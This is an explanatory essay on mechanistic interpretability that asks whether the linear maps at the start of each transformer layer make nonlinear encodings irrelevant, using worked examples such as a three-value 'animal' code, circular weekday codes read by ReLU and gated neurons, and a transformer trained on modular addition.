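# Does linear readout by later layers make nonlinear encodings irrelevant to interpretability?

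## How transformer layers store and read information

A large language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Almost all such models are transformers, neural networks that pass each token through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At every layer, the network holds one vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what activations contain and how the network computes with them.

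Much interpretability research relies on the linear representation hypothesis (LRH), roughly the claim that a network represents each property of its input as a direction in the space of activations. One common argument for relying on it is that every layer begins by applying a linear map to the activation it receives, so the layer would seem unable to use information in any other format, and researchers could ignore that information. Whether this follows depends on what the layer computes after the linear map and on which of several properties people mean by "linear".

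A linear map multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix. Each output number is a dot product, w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, which is a weighted sum of the input numbers. Doubling the input doubles the output, and the output for a sum of two vectors is the sum of their outputs.

### The residual stream

A transformer starts by looking up a vector for each token, its embedding. Each layer, or block, then has two parts: an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Neither part replaces the activation. Each computes an update and adds it on:

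x after the block = x before the block + attention update + MLP update

The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers pass information through it. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector. The added vector stays in the sum unless a later component adds its negative.

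The stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but many more neurons than that write to it. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred neurons per dimension have already written to the stream. The individual coordinates also have no special meaning, because one could rotate every activation and adjust the surrounding matrices to match without changing the model's behavior. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions instead of trying to interpret individual coordinates.

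Some recent models widen this channel. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with several parallel streams, but each layer still receives a single vector of the ordinary width, a weighted sum of the streams. The formulas for the readers therefore apply to that vector. However, *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly.

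### What each reader computes

A reader is any later component that takes an activation as input. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents the main readers in a common notation, leaving out the additive bias terms because recent models such as Llama omit them.

**Normalization** comes first, because modern models rescale the activation before each attention layer and each MLP. The usual form today is RMSNorm:

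norm(x) = γ ⊙ x / r(x), with r(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

Here d is the number of dimensions, γ is a fixed vector of learned scale factors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Multiplying by γ is linear, and one can merge it into the next matrix. Dividing by r(x) is not linear, because r(x) depends on x. Doubling the activation, for example, leaves the output unchanged. The division moves every activation onto a sphere of radius √d. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which is linear, and adds a fixed offset. Elhage and colleagues set normalization aside in their analysis because it is linear up to a variable scaling. That simplification is reasonable for many purposes, but it leaves out the part that acts on a vector's length.

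**An MLP neuron** takes one dot product and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function g:

n = g(w · x)

A common choice of g is ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The neuron then writes n times a fixed output vector to the stream. The reading w · x and the writing are both linear, and only g is nonlinear. The neuron's response depends on x only through w · x, so two activations with the same dot product produce the same response. But an MLP has thousands of neurons, each with its own w, and the next layer receives their combined output.

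**A gated MLP neuron** takes two dot products and multiplies them, after passing one through a nonlinear function:

n = swish(w · x) × (v · x), with swish(a) = a / (1 + e⁻ᵃ)

For large positive a, swish(a) is close to a, so the neuron computes approximately (w · x)(v · x), a second-degree function of the activation. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested this design, SwiGLU, and several related ones, holding the number of parameters and the amount of computation constant. On held-out text, the plain ReLU network reached a log-perplexity of 1.677 (lower is better) and SwiGLU reached 1.636. A "bilinear" version, which multiplies the two dot products without applying swish, reached 1.648, so in this experiment the multiplication alone gave most of the gain. Shazeer offered no explanation for why gating helps.

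The gated form is now common. The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families all adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), and Google's Gemma uses a close variant. Current open models also share much of their design. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined the 48 language-model architectures added to the Hugging Face transformers library in 2025 and found that 39 take at least two of their three core blocks from another model's code, most often Llama's, though part of that figure reflects how the library's programmers write code.

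**An attention head** compares the activation x at the current position with the activation y at each position up to and including the current one. The score for one pair is

s = (Qx) · (Ky) / √k

where Q and K are learned matrices that map activations down to k dimensions, often 64 or 128. The vector Qx is the query and Ky is the key. Both are linear in their own activation. The score multiplies them together, so it is linear in x if y stays fixed and linear in y if x stays fixed, but not linear in the two jointly. Mathematicians call such a function bilinear. A softmax then turns the scores for all positions into positive weights that sum to one, which is a nonlinear step, and the head writes a weighted sum of linearly transformed activations to the stream.

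Several recent models, including Qwen3 and OLMo 2, normalize the query and the key before the dot product, a step called QK-norm. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a report on a small, fully documented model, explains that this stops the scores from growing too large. QK-norm also means that the length of a query or key no longer affects the score.

**The output layer** normalizes the last activation and takes one dot product for every token t in the vocabulary:

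logit of t = uₜ · norm(x)

A softmax converts these logits into the probabilities of the next token. Apart from the normalization, each logit is a purely linear reading.

### Linear representation and linear accessibility

All of these readers take dot products between the activation and fixed vectors, so it matters whether a dot product can recover the value of something the network tracks. This property is separate from how the network builds the activation. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines the two separately, whereas earlier work had often treated them as equivalent.

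In their framework a feature is a function that assigns a number to each text, for instance how positive its sentiment is. Suppose there are m features with values z₁, …, zₘ, and let f be the activation that the network produces for the text. *Linear representation* means that there are fixed vectors a₁, …, aₘ such that

f = Az = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

with the vectors aᵢ as the columns of the matrix A. Garg and colleagues call these the representation vectors. *Linear accessibility* restricts the way out and not the way in. It requires, for each feature, a probe vector bᵢ such that

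|bᵢ · f − zᵢ| < ε

for every text in some specified set, where ε is the error one is willing to tolerate.

Their illustration has two features, "cat" and "happy," whose representation vectors are not orthogonal. For example, if cat has the representation vector (1, 0) and happy has (1, 1), a text with cat value 2 and happy value 3 has the activation 2(1, 0) + 3(1, 1) = (5, 3). Taking the dot product with cat's own representation vector gives 5 instead of 2, because happy adds 3. The probe vector (1, −1) gives 5 − 3 = 2, the correct value for cat, and the probe vector (0, 1) gives 3, the correct value for happy. Each probe works because it is orthogonal to the other feature's representation vector.

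The dot product of feature i's probe vector bᵢ with feature j's representation vector aⱼ measures how much feature j interferes with a reading of feature i. In general, accessibility requires the total interference to stay small. Different features can still have representation vectors that are not orthogonal, and a feature's probe vector can point in a different direction from its representation vector. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which these two vectors are almost orthogonal while all the representation vectors point in nearly the same direction. Such cases require long vectors. If every representation and probe vector has length one and the permitted error shrinks to zero, the two vectors for a feature coincide and different features become orthogonal.

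Features can be represented linearly without being linearly accessible. Suppose three features have representation vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in two dimensions, and at most one feature is ever present, always with value 1. The activation then identifies the feature, but no dot product can detect the third one. It would have to give 0 on (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it would also give 0 on (1, 1). Garg and colleagues prove more generally that storing features so that dot products can recover them takes more dimensions than storing them so that some method, linear or not, can.

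Linear readout also doesn't imply linear representation. Suppose the activation is (z, z²). The probe vector (1, 0) recovers z perfectly, but the activation traces a parabola as z varies, so it is not z times any fixed vector. One could treat z² as a second feature, which would make the representation linear. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Toy Models of Superposition* that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

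### Probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders

Most of the evidence on how networks encode information comes from three tools. One is the probe, a small model that researchers train to predict a variable from activations. A linear probe uses only a dot product and perhaps an offset, while a nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer. If a probe succeeds, the information is present in a form that the probe can extract, but the network may not use it.

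Researchers address that gap with interventions. They edit an activation partway through a computation, for example by adding a vector to it, and check whether the network's later behaviour changes as they predicted.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for features without anyone naming them in advance. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, which can have millions of entries. Its encoder uses dot products to estimate how strongly each entry is present, and its decoder adds the entries together. In Garg and colleagues' terms, the encoder weights are probe vectors and the decoder weights are representation vectors, so the method assumes both kinds of linearity.

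Experiments on a small transformer trained to predict moves in the board game Othello show how the first two tools work together, and how a linear code can look nonlinear when probes are trained on the wrong features. Martin Wattenberg and colleagues found that a nonlinear probe could recover the state of the board from the model's activations, and that editing the activations to match a different board made the model produce moves that were legal on that board. Linear probes were only 62 to 75% accurate, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026). Neel Nanda then trained linear probes to tell "my colour" from "the opponent's colour" instead of black from white, and accuracy rose to 99%. The model played both sides and had encoded each square relative to the player whose turn it was. Linear edits along the new directions also changed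 the model's moves.

### Versions of the linear representation hypothesis

The modern use of the term goes back to Elhage and colleagues in 2022, who called a representation linear if "features correspond to directions in activation space." The activation vector f is then the sum of the features' directions, each scaled by the feature's value. This is written f = Az, where the columns of A are the directions and z contains the values. Only this step from feature values to activations has to be linear. The features themselves are almost certainly complicated nonlinear functions of the input text. The same paper proposed that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using almost orthogonal directions, which is called superposition. This works as long as few features are active at once.

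That wording leaves open how many features it covers. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguished two versions of the linear representation hypothesis (LRH). The weak LRH holds that "some or many features" that networks use have their own direction. The strong LRH holds that all of them do, "or the vast majority." Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought there was already considerable evidence for the weak version but that the strong version was much more speculative, since finding many linear features is little evidence about the rest. In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title than "could be wrong." Only the strong version would justify ignoring nonlinear encodings.

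In a 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2022 paper, raised a different problem. Olah wrote that the original definition had conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah now counts only the second as linearity. It means that the vectors of features add when the features are present together, and that a feature's vector gets longer without changing direction when the feature is more intense.

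This allows features with several dimensions. A one-dimensional feature has one direction and one number, its intensity. A multidimensional feature could be a ring of points, say one for each day of the week, where the vector's direction gives the day and its length gives the intensity. Each point on the ring, scaled up or down, acts as a one-dimensional feature for that day, so probes and interventions that target one fixed meaning can work as before. Continuity would make the ring a single feature rather than seven separate ones, as in Olah's example of a model that places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday.

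But neighbouring points on such a ring are nearly parallel, so they are hard to tell apart with one dot product. Olah considered also requiring that a feature be "almost linearly readable," but left this undecided. So this version of the LRH concerns linear representation and leaves open whether features must also be linearly accessible.

Whether an encoding counts as evidence against the LRH depends on the version of the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues list circular encodings of weekdays and months among the counterexamples to the strong LRH. Under Olah's definition, the same circles can count as linear, as long as they add to other features and scale with intensity.

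Lee and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the weak version: nothing could refute it. A defender can dismiss any nonlinear feature as not one of the "some." They want every claim to name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset, and earlier results support this. The Othello probes failed or succeeded depending on the feature. GloVe, an older set of word vectors, scored 75% on one test of analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to what" and under 30% on a larger one. The main theoretical arguments for linear structure cover only the last layer before the output, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network.

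They also ask authors to state which of two claims they are making. The first is that a linear map can decode the feature from the activation to within a given average error. Lee and colleagues call this being "linearly represented," but it is much closer to what Garg and colleagues call linear accessibility, since it places no condition on how the network built the activation. The second is that the network uses the representation. Supporting this claim requires an intervention that changes the output in the predicted way. A successful linear probe supports the first claim but does not test the second.

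## The argument that used information must be linearly readable

The argument from linear maps goes back to a short passage in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where Elhage and colleagues gave three reasons to expect networks to use linear codes. The best known is that linear codes make features "linearly accessible." A typical layer is a linear function followed by a nonlinear one, so if the previous layer represents a feature linearly, a single neuron can "select it" and respond to it consistently. With a nonlinear code, the model could not do this "in a single step," though they granted that a network could retrieve the information by using several layers. They called it an intuition that such codes are generally inefficient.

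Another of their reasons is that even a very simple layer tends to produce features whose strength shows up as distance along a direction, because a neuron responds more strongly the better its input matches its template of weights. They also expected linear codes to help with generalization. If "French" has its own direction, the weights that respond to French keep working in sentences unlike any in the training data. Both reasons suggest that training favours linear codes, but neither rules out nonlinear ones.

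The point about accessibility can look more like a proof. Without its qualifier, it becomes the following argument:

1. Every reader begins by applying a linear map to the activation.
2. Information that the map discards cannot affect what the reader does.
3. So any information the network uses is linearly accessible.
4. So interpretability researchers can ignore other encodings.

Step 3 reverses the reasoning of Elhage and colleagues, who argued that linear codes are easy to read, not that any code that is read must be linear. But a lot of research treats step 4 as safe to assume. Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and a substantial share of those they classified assume the hypothesis to justify linear probes, sparse autoencoders or steering vectors.

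### What the linear map has to preserve

Steps 1 and 2 are correct if we ignore normalization. If W is the reader's linear map, everything the reader computes has the form h(Wx) for some function h. Two activations with the same Wx get the same response, so a reader can respond to a variable only if W maps activations with different values of that variable to different outputs.

The mistake is in step 3. A variable is linearly accessible only if a single dot product gives its value, and the first two steps don't imply that h is linear. The map must preserve the coordinates that carry the variable, but the variable can be any function of those coordinates.

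The LessWrong post *thoughts on toy models of superposition* gives an example in which a network represents two animals along one direction. The position a along this direction is 0 for neither animal, 1 for a cat and 2 for a dog. A linear map that preserves a preserves all the network's information about the animals. But a readout for "cat" has to return 0, 1 and 0 at these three points, and no linear function does that. Its value at a = 1 is always the average of its values at a = 0 and a = 2, so if it is close to zero for "neither" and "dog," it is also close to zero for "cat." Even with an added offset, the best possible readout is off by one half at one or more of these points.

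According to the post, using different magnitudes would in theory let a single direction hold arbitrarily many features, so it isn't obvious in advance that a model would avoid this code. The post still treats avoidance as the intuitive expectation, because the code makes the information harder to recover.

For an MLP, step 2 rarely rules out any code. An MLP usually has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so its first matrix discards nothing unless its weights are degenerate. An attention head's query map, by contrast, keeps so few dimensions that most directions cannot affect the query. A researcher can learn from this which subspace to look in, but not how the values are arranged inside it.

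### One neuron and one block

The argument conflates three claims. The first, about coordinates, is that a block can only use information that its linear maps preserve. This is true almost by definition and is compatible with any encoding. The second claim is about a single neuron, and the third is about a whole block.

The claim is that a single neuron can pick out a variable in one step only if one dot product with the activation is enough to do so. This is true of the ordinary neurons that Elhage and colleagues had in mind. Such a neuron computes g(w · x + b), where b is an offset. When g is ReLU, the neuron's output never falls as w · x rises. In the animal code, a neuron that computes ReLU(a − 1) returns 0, 0 and 1, so it detects dogs. No single ReLU neuron can detect cats, because its output would have to rise and then fall.

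The dog neuron's threshold does let it do something that a plain dot product can't. Garg and colleagues examined how much this helps when a network stores very many features. Suppose at most k of m possible features are present in any one text. The number of dimensions needed grows roughly as k log(m/k) if any decoding method is allowed, but roughly as k² log m if the decoder has to be linear, where their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about log k. Doubling the number of features present at once therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed when any decoder is allowed and quadruples them when it has to be linear. They also proved that the lower bound for linear decoding still holds when each feature is either present or absent and a threshold on a dot product has to detect it. Giving each probe an offset and an activation function therefore does little to raise the number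 of features a layer can store.

Gated neurons, which most current language models use, weaken the claim. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, a and b, each either 1 or −1, and the variable is whether their signs agree. This is the "exclusive or" problem, and no threshold on a single dot product solves it. A single SwiGLU neuron can solve it in one step, using two dot products to compute swish(a) × b. Since swish(a) always has the same sign as a, the product is positive when the signs agree and negative when they differ.

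The claim about a whole block is false in general, even with plain ReLU neurons, because an MLP adds up the outputs of many neurons. Two are enough to detect cats:

| Input | a | ReLU(a) | ReLU(a − 1) | ReLU(a) − 2 × ReLU(a − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| dog | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The block can write the last column to the residual stream along a new direction, where later layers can read "cat" with one dot product. The block has then used information that was not linearly readable in its input. An MLP with enough neurons can approximate any continuous function of its input over a bounded range, and the same method lets it read a circular code.

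Gradient descent can find circuits of this kind. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compute absolute values, which a linear readout also cannot compute. Each absolute value needs only two ReLU neurons, since |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a).

This also affects how to read their remark that retrieving a nonlinear code takes "multiple layers." A single MLP block contains two linear maps with a nonlinear function between them, which is enough to decode many nonlinear codes. Researchers usually compare the residual stream before and after the whole block, so they treat it as one step.

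Some evidence suggests that language models use information that a linear map can't extract. Lee and colleagues describe work by Hernandez and colleagues, who looked for linear maps from a model's activation for a subject, such as a country, to its final activation for a related object, such as the capital. These maps worked well for countries and capitals but not for companies and their chief executives, although the model had learned both relations well. Merullo and colleagues later found that the maps tend to work when the subject and object often appear together in the training data, and to fail when they rarely do. Each layer starts with a linear map, but that can't explain the difference, because the same layers read both kinds of fact. However, because the test spans many layers, it doesn't show which of them does the nonlinear computation.

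Step 4 could still be good advice if nonlinear codes were rare. Elhage and colleagues thought they probably were, because such codes may be hard for gradient descent to learn, may take too many neurons to be worthwhile, and would need to be unpacked before a model could compute with them naturally. They described their comparison of the resources required in large models as "just intuition." These are reasonable grounds for guessing that nonlinear codes are rare, but the linear maps themselves don't establish that they are.

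### The output layer

The argument is at its strongest at the output layer, because no further neurons come after it. Let λ be the last activation after normalization, so that the logit of token t is uₜ · λ. The softmax divides all the exponentiated logits by the same sum, which cancels when one compares two tokens:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = (u_queen − u_king) · λ

The log-odds between any two tokens are therefore exactly linear in λ.

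Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, built a theory on this property. They considered concepts with two values, such as male and female, and defined each concept through pairs of words that differ only in that respect, like "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman." If the difference between the two output vectors points in the same direction for every pair, then the dot product of λ with that direction gives the log-odds within each pair, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair. They also proved that, under their definitions, adding a suitable vector to λ makes one value of the concept more likely without affecting any concept that can vary independently of it.

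In a talk on this work, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch (2023) said that researchers had been using "linear" for three things with no obvious connection: parallel differences between word vectors, successful linear probes, and successful steering vectors. At the output layer, the softmax and a suitable choice of inner product (the rule for measuring lengths and angles) connect the three. But the theorem about probes assumes parallel differences, and whether a given concept meets that condition is an empirical question. Park and colleagues tested it on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the condition held for gender, translation and plurality, among others, but not for the part-whole relation.

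In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) tried to explain why the differences would become parallel during training. In their model, every token corresponds to a list of yes-or-no concepts, and a context determines some of them and leaves others open. The predicted probability of a token again depends on the dot product between a context vector and a token vector.

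Their first result concerns contexts that leave a concept open, and it assumes the model has learned the same log-odds for this concept whatever the other concepts are. If two tokens differ only in this concept, the difference between their vectors then has the same dot product with the vector of every such context. The part of the difference that lies in the span of those context vectors is therefore the same for every such pair of tokens.

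Their other main result applies when the context determines a concept's value. A token with the wrong value should then have probability zero, which a softmax can only approach by making the gap between logits ever larger. Jiang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version of this training problem, gradient descent turns all the difference vectors for a concept toward one direction. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between token difference vectors for the same concept was at least 0.97, where 1 means parallel. They also compared contexts in different languages with pairs of tokens in LLaMA-2. Matching concepts were better aligned than others, but the similarities were lower than in the simulations.

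Neither theory implies anything definite about earlier layers. Both begin with the formula for the output probabilities, and Jiang and colleagues assign a vector to each context without modeling the layers that compute it. If x is the activation at some earlier layer, then λ = F(x), where F is the computation done by the remaining layers. The log-odds are linear in F(x), but F is nonlinear, so they are generally not linear in x. Lee and colleagues therefore object to using these theorems to justify claims about intermediate layers. Jiang and colleagues also conclude that linear structure doesn't depend on the choice of architecture, so their explanation, if correct, doesn't rely on each layer beginning with a linear map.

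Even the output layer can decode the animal code. Suppose the tokens "neither," "cat" and "dog" are numbered t = 0, 1 and 2, and token t has the logit 2ta − t². This is linear in a, and a coordinate that always equals 1 can supply the constant term. The logit equals a² − (a − t)², and a² is the same for every token, so the token whose number is closest to a gets the highest probability. As a rises from 0 to 2, the probability of "cat" rises and then falls, although the log-odds between any two tokens are linear in a. The same formula works for any number of tokens.

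This may help explain why experiments in Lee and colleagues' survey found nonlinear representations most often in the last layer, where the theory of linear structure is best developed. One example is a spiral that several models use for numbers in two-digit addition. Linear log-odds limit how the output layer compares tokens, but they don't require each token or value to have its own direction.

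### Redescribing a nonlinear code as linear

Elhage and colleagues mention a reply that would cover all of these cases, which is that even nonlinear codes can be seen as linear representations "with more exotic features." We can always do this for a variable with finitely many values by defining a separate feature for each value. The feature equals 1 when the variable has that value and 0 otherwise, and its representation vector is the activation for that value. The activation is then a sum of fixed vectors scaled by feature values, whatever shape the original code had.

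In the animal code, this gives

a = 1 × cat + 2 × dog

which satisfies the definition of linear representation. But cat is still not linearly accessible, and step 3 was about accessibility. The new description changes what one calls the code without making it any easier to read.

One could instead treat a itself as the feature. It is then linearly represented and linearly accessible, but it means "cat" at one level and "dog" at another. A researcher who finds this direction still has to work out what its levels mean, which is the part of the code that one can ignore according to step 4.

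Smith, who distinguished the strong and weak versions of the LRH, discussed this kind of rescue in the comments on *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. If "feature" means a linear direction with a specific function in the model, then a mechanism that is hard to describe in those terms is evidence against the hypothesis. One could save the hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely, which Smith called "a common move." When a commenter asked whether MLPs were already a straightforward counterexample to the hypothesis, Smith agreed that this was the most natural interpretation. Smith traced the opposite view to *Toy Models of Superposition*, which had suggested that MLPs might work mainly by approximately manipulating linear subspaces, with everything else acting like noise.

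Lee and colleagues object that nothing could refute the weak LRH. The objection is even stronger here, because redescribing the feature would protect the strong version from refutation too. They propose defining the feature before testing it, by stating its possible values, the rule that assigns a value to each input, the measure of error and the largest acceptable error.

The animal code shows why so much detail is necessary. Suppose the three cases are equally common and the question is "Is it a cat?" The best linear probe with a threshold is right two times out of three, no better than always answering no. If the question is instead "Which of the three is it?", and the probe may compute one linear score per answer and choose the highest, the scores 0, 2a − 1 and 4a − 4 give the right answer every time. Lee and colleagues' definition allows both tests, so the same activations can fail one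 and pass the other. Once the question is fixed, the result can count against the hypothesis.

Redescription can also be a real discovery, as it was with the Othello board. "My colour" and "the opponent's colour" are simple features, definable without looking at the activations, so they could have failed the probing and editing tests. A feature defined afterwards to match the shape of the code would fit any activations.

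Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, offer a more general way to tell when two descriptions are equivalent. They ask authors to state which transformations of the activations change only the description. Invertible linear maps are a natural candidate, because one can often apply such a map to the activations and undo it in the weights that follow without changing what the model computes. No invertible linear map can turn the animal code, which varies along one line, into a code with independent directions for cats and dogs, which spans a plane, so by this standard the two codes are different representations, whatever one calls their features.

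The same standard is more favourable to circular codes. An invertible linear map takes a plane to a plane, so Yao and colleagues consider circles for days and months compatible with linearity, as long as the claim is about a two-dimensional subspace and not a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Their circles are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, but one dimension is not enough to represent them. That claim is substantive and could be false for a particular variable. It does not specify how the values are arranged within the plane or how a later layer distinguishes them.

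## How an MLP layer reads a circular code

A linear map can pass a circle to the next layer intact because a circle lies in a plane. That layer still has to distinguish the points on the circle. The seven days of the week are an example of how much of that work a single neuron can do.

Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday and place them evenly around a circle, about 51.4° apart. Day d then has the angle θ = 51.4° × d and the activation

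h = (cos θ, sin θ)

Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97).

### What one dot product recovers

Every dot product with h is a cosine wave. If φ is the angle of the vector w, then w · h = |w| cos(θ − φ), which peaks at one point of the circle and is lowest at the opposite point. The day number has a different shape. It climbs steadily from 0 to 6 and then drops back to 0. The best linear fit, including an offset, is

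day ≈ 3 − cos θ − 2.08 sin θ

| Day | Number | Best linear estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 2.00 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.75 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 1.20 |
| Thursday | 3 | 3.00 |
| Friday | 4 | 4.80 |
| Saturday | 5 | 5.25 |
| Sunday | 6 | 4.00 |

This fit explains only about 66% of the variance in the day number. It puts Monday after Wednesday and Sunday before Friday, so a linear readout can't recover the day number.

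Any function of the seven days is the sum of a constant and waves that complete one, two or three cycles per week. A dot product with an offset can produce only the constant and the one-cycle wave, so it misses the variance in the faster waves. Those waves account for 34% of the variance in the day number and 95% of the variance in the answer to "Is it Monday, Wednesday or Friday?"

### What thresholds add

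Let w be Wednesday's own activation, (−0.22, 0.97). Its dot product with h is 1 on Wednesday, cos 51.4° ≈ 0.62 on Tuesday and Thursday, and lower on the other days. The neuron

ReLU(w · h − cos 51.4°)

therefore returns 0.38 on Wednesday and 0 on the other six days. A similar neuron exists for every day. This is easier than detecting "cat" in the animal code, because on a circle no point lies on a straight line between two others.

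One neuron can also detect several adjacent days. If w points halfway between Saturday and Sunday, the dot product is 0.90 for both and at most 0.22 for the other days, so a threshold of 0.22 makes the neuron a weekend detector.

A single ReLU neuron cannot pick out Monday, Wednesday and Friday. It thresholds one dot product, which divides the circle along a straight line into at most two arcs, and any arc containing all three days also contains other days. Three neurons can pick them out, one for each day, if the layer adds their outputs.

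A bank of seven neurons can compute any function of the day. Scale each neuron's output so that it equals 1 on its own day, and call the outputs n₀ to n₆. Then

F(0) n₀ + F(1) n₁ + … + F(6) n₆

equals F(d) on every day d, and the values of F are simply the layer's output weights. If F(d) = d, the day number becomes linearly accessible to later layers. These weights are exact only at the seven days. A variable such as the time of day, which can take any value in between, needs a larger bank and gets an approximation.

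The weakness of this method is that the neuron's response shrinks as more values share a circle. The Wednesday neuron responds with 0.38 on Wednesday, but the same design gives 0.13 for twelve months and only 0.002 for a hundred values. A little noise in the activation would swamp a signal that small, so a network would probably spread a large set of values over several circles.

### Exact products from gated neurons

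Adding a number of days to a weekday takes more than thresholds. Suppose a model has to work out which day comes four days after Saturday, and attention has already brought both the day and the number to one position. The activation there contains cos a, sin a, cos b and sin b, where a is Saturday's angle and b is the angle for four days. Over all pairs of a weekday and a number of days, a linear fit from these four values explains none of the variance in cos(a + b).

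A bank of ReLU neurons could store the answers as a lookup table. Each neuron would add two dot products, one for each circle, which reach a total of 2 for its own pair and at most 1.62 for any other. This takes 49 neurons, one per pair. The trigonometric identities

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

need far fewer, provided that the layer can multiply.

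Gated neurons can multiply exactly, despite the curve in their swish function (also called SiLU). For any number g,

swish(g) − swish(−g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ) + g / (1 + eᵍ) = g

because the two fractions 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ) and 1 / (1 + eᵍ) add up to 1. The series for swish in *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026) gives another way to see this: it consists of g/2 and even powers of g, and the even powers cancel in the subtraction.

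Now take two gated neurons that share the second dot product u, give them the gates g and −g, and give them opposite output weights. Together they contribute

swish(g) × u − swish(−g) × u = g × u

for all values of g and u. Two such pairs compute cos(a + b). Saturday is day 5, so cos a = −0.223 and sin a = −0.975. For four days, cos b = −0.901 and sin b = −0.434.

| Gate | Second dot product | Neuron's response | Output weight | Contribution |
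|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos a = −0.223 | cos b = −0.901 | 0.089 | +1 | 0.089 |
| −cos a = 0.223 | cos b = −0.901 | −0.111 | −1 | 0.111 |
| sin a = −0.975 | sin b = −0.434 | 0.116 | −1 | −0.116 |
| −sin a = 0.975 | sin b = −0.434 | −0.307 | +1 | −0.307 |

The contributions add up to −0.223. Four more neurons give sin(a + b) = 0.975, and the point (−0.223, 0.975) represents Wednesday. The sum 5 + 4 = 9 wraps around to 2 without a separate step to subtract 7. The same eight neurons would work for a week of any length, whereas the lookup table grows with the square of the number of days.

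The result is again a point on a circle, but the output layer can decode it. If the logit for the day at angle c is

cos c cos(a + b) + sin c sin(a + b) = cos(a + b − c)

then it is linear in the new activation and highest for the correct day.

Ungated neurons have to approximate the product. *Approximation Capabilities of Feedforward Neural Networks with GELU Activations* (2025) uses a standard construction that rewrites xy as ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4 and approximates each square with several neurons. The error can be made arbitrarily small, but not zero.

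Products are also limited in which sets of days they can pick out. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) explains that without the swish, each output of a gated layer is a quadratic form in the input. On the weekday circle, quadratic forms produce waves of up to two cycles per week. The three-cycle wave accounts for 84% of the variance of the Monday-Wednesday-Friday set, so a layer that only multiplied would need thresholds or a second layer to pick out those days.

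### A transformer trained on modular addition

Trained networks do use circles in this way, at least on small tasks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. The model had 512 ReLU neurons and no gates or normalization. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right. It had far too few neurons for a lookup table with one neuron per pair.

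The model's embeddings put every number on several circles. On circle k, the number a has the angle 2πka/113, so the numbers go around more times when k is larger. Later parts of the model use five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one circle, some numbers would get nearly equal scores. On the circle with k = 14, two numbers that differ by 8 almost coincide (the cosine of the angle between them is 0.998), but with k = 35 they are nearly opposite (−0.990). Adding the scores from all five circles gives one number a clearly higher score than the rest.

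The MLP's neurons affected the logits through ten directions in the 512-dimensional space of neuron outputs, with one cosine direction and one sine direction for each circle. The cosine or sine of the angle for a + b explained 93 to 98% of the variance in the neurons' combined output along each direction. Keeping only the part of the neuron outputs that lay along these ten directions halved the test loss. Removing that part made the model worse than uniform guessing. These interventions show that the model depends on the circles.

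The training history bears on the guess by Elhage and colleagues that nonlinear codes may take too many neurons to be worthwhile. The network first memorised its training pairs, within about 1,400 passes through the data, and later switched to circles. It switched only with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, or another form of regularization. Nanda and colleagues concluded that training favoured the circular solution because it needed smaller weights. The curved code was therefore the more efficient one on this task, but a task that wraps around is about the most favourable case for a circle.

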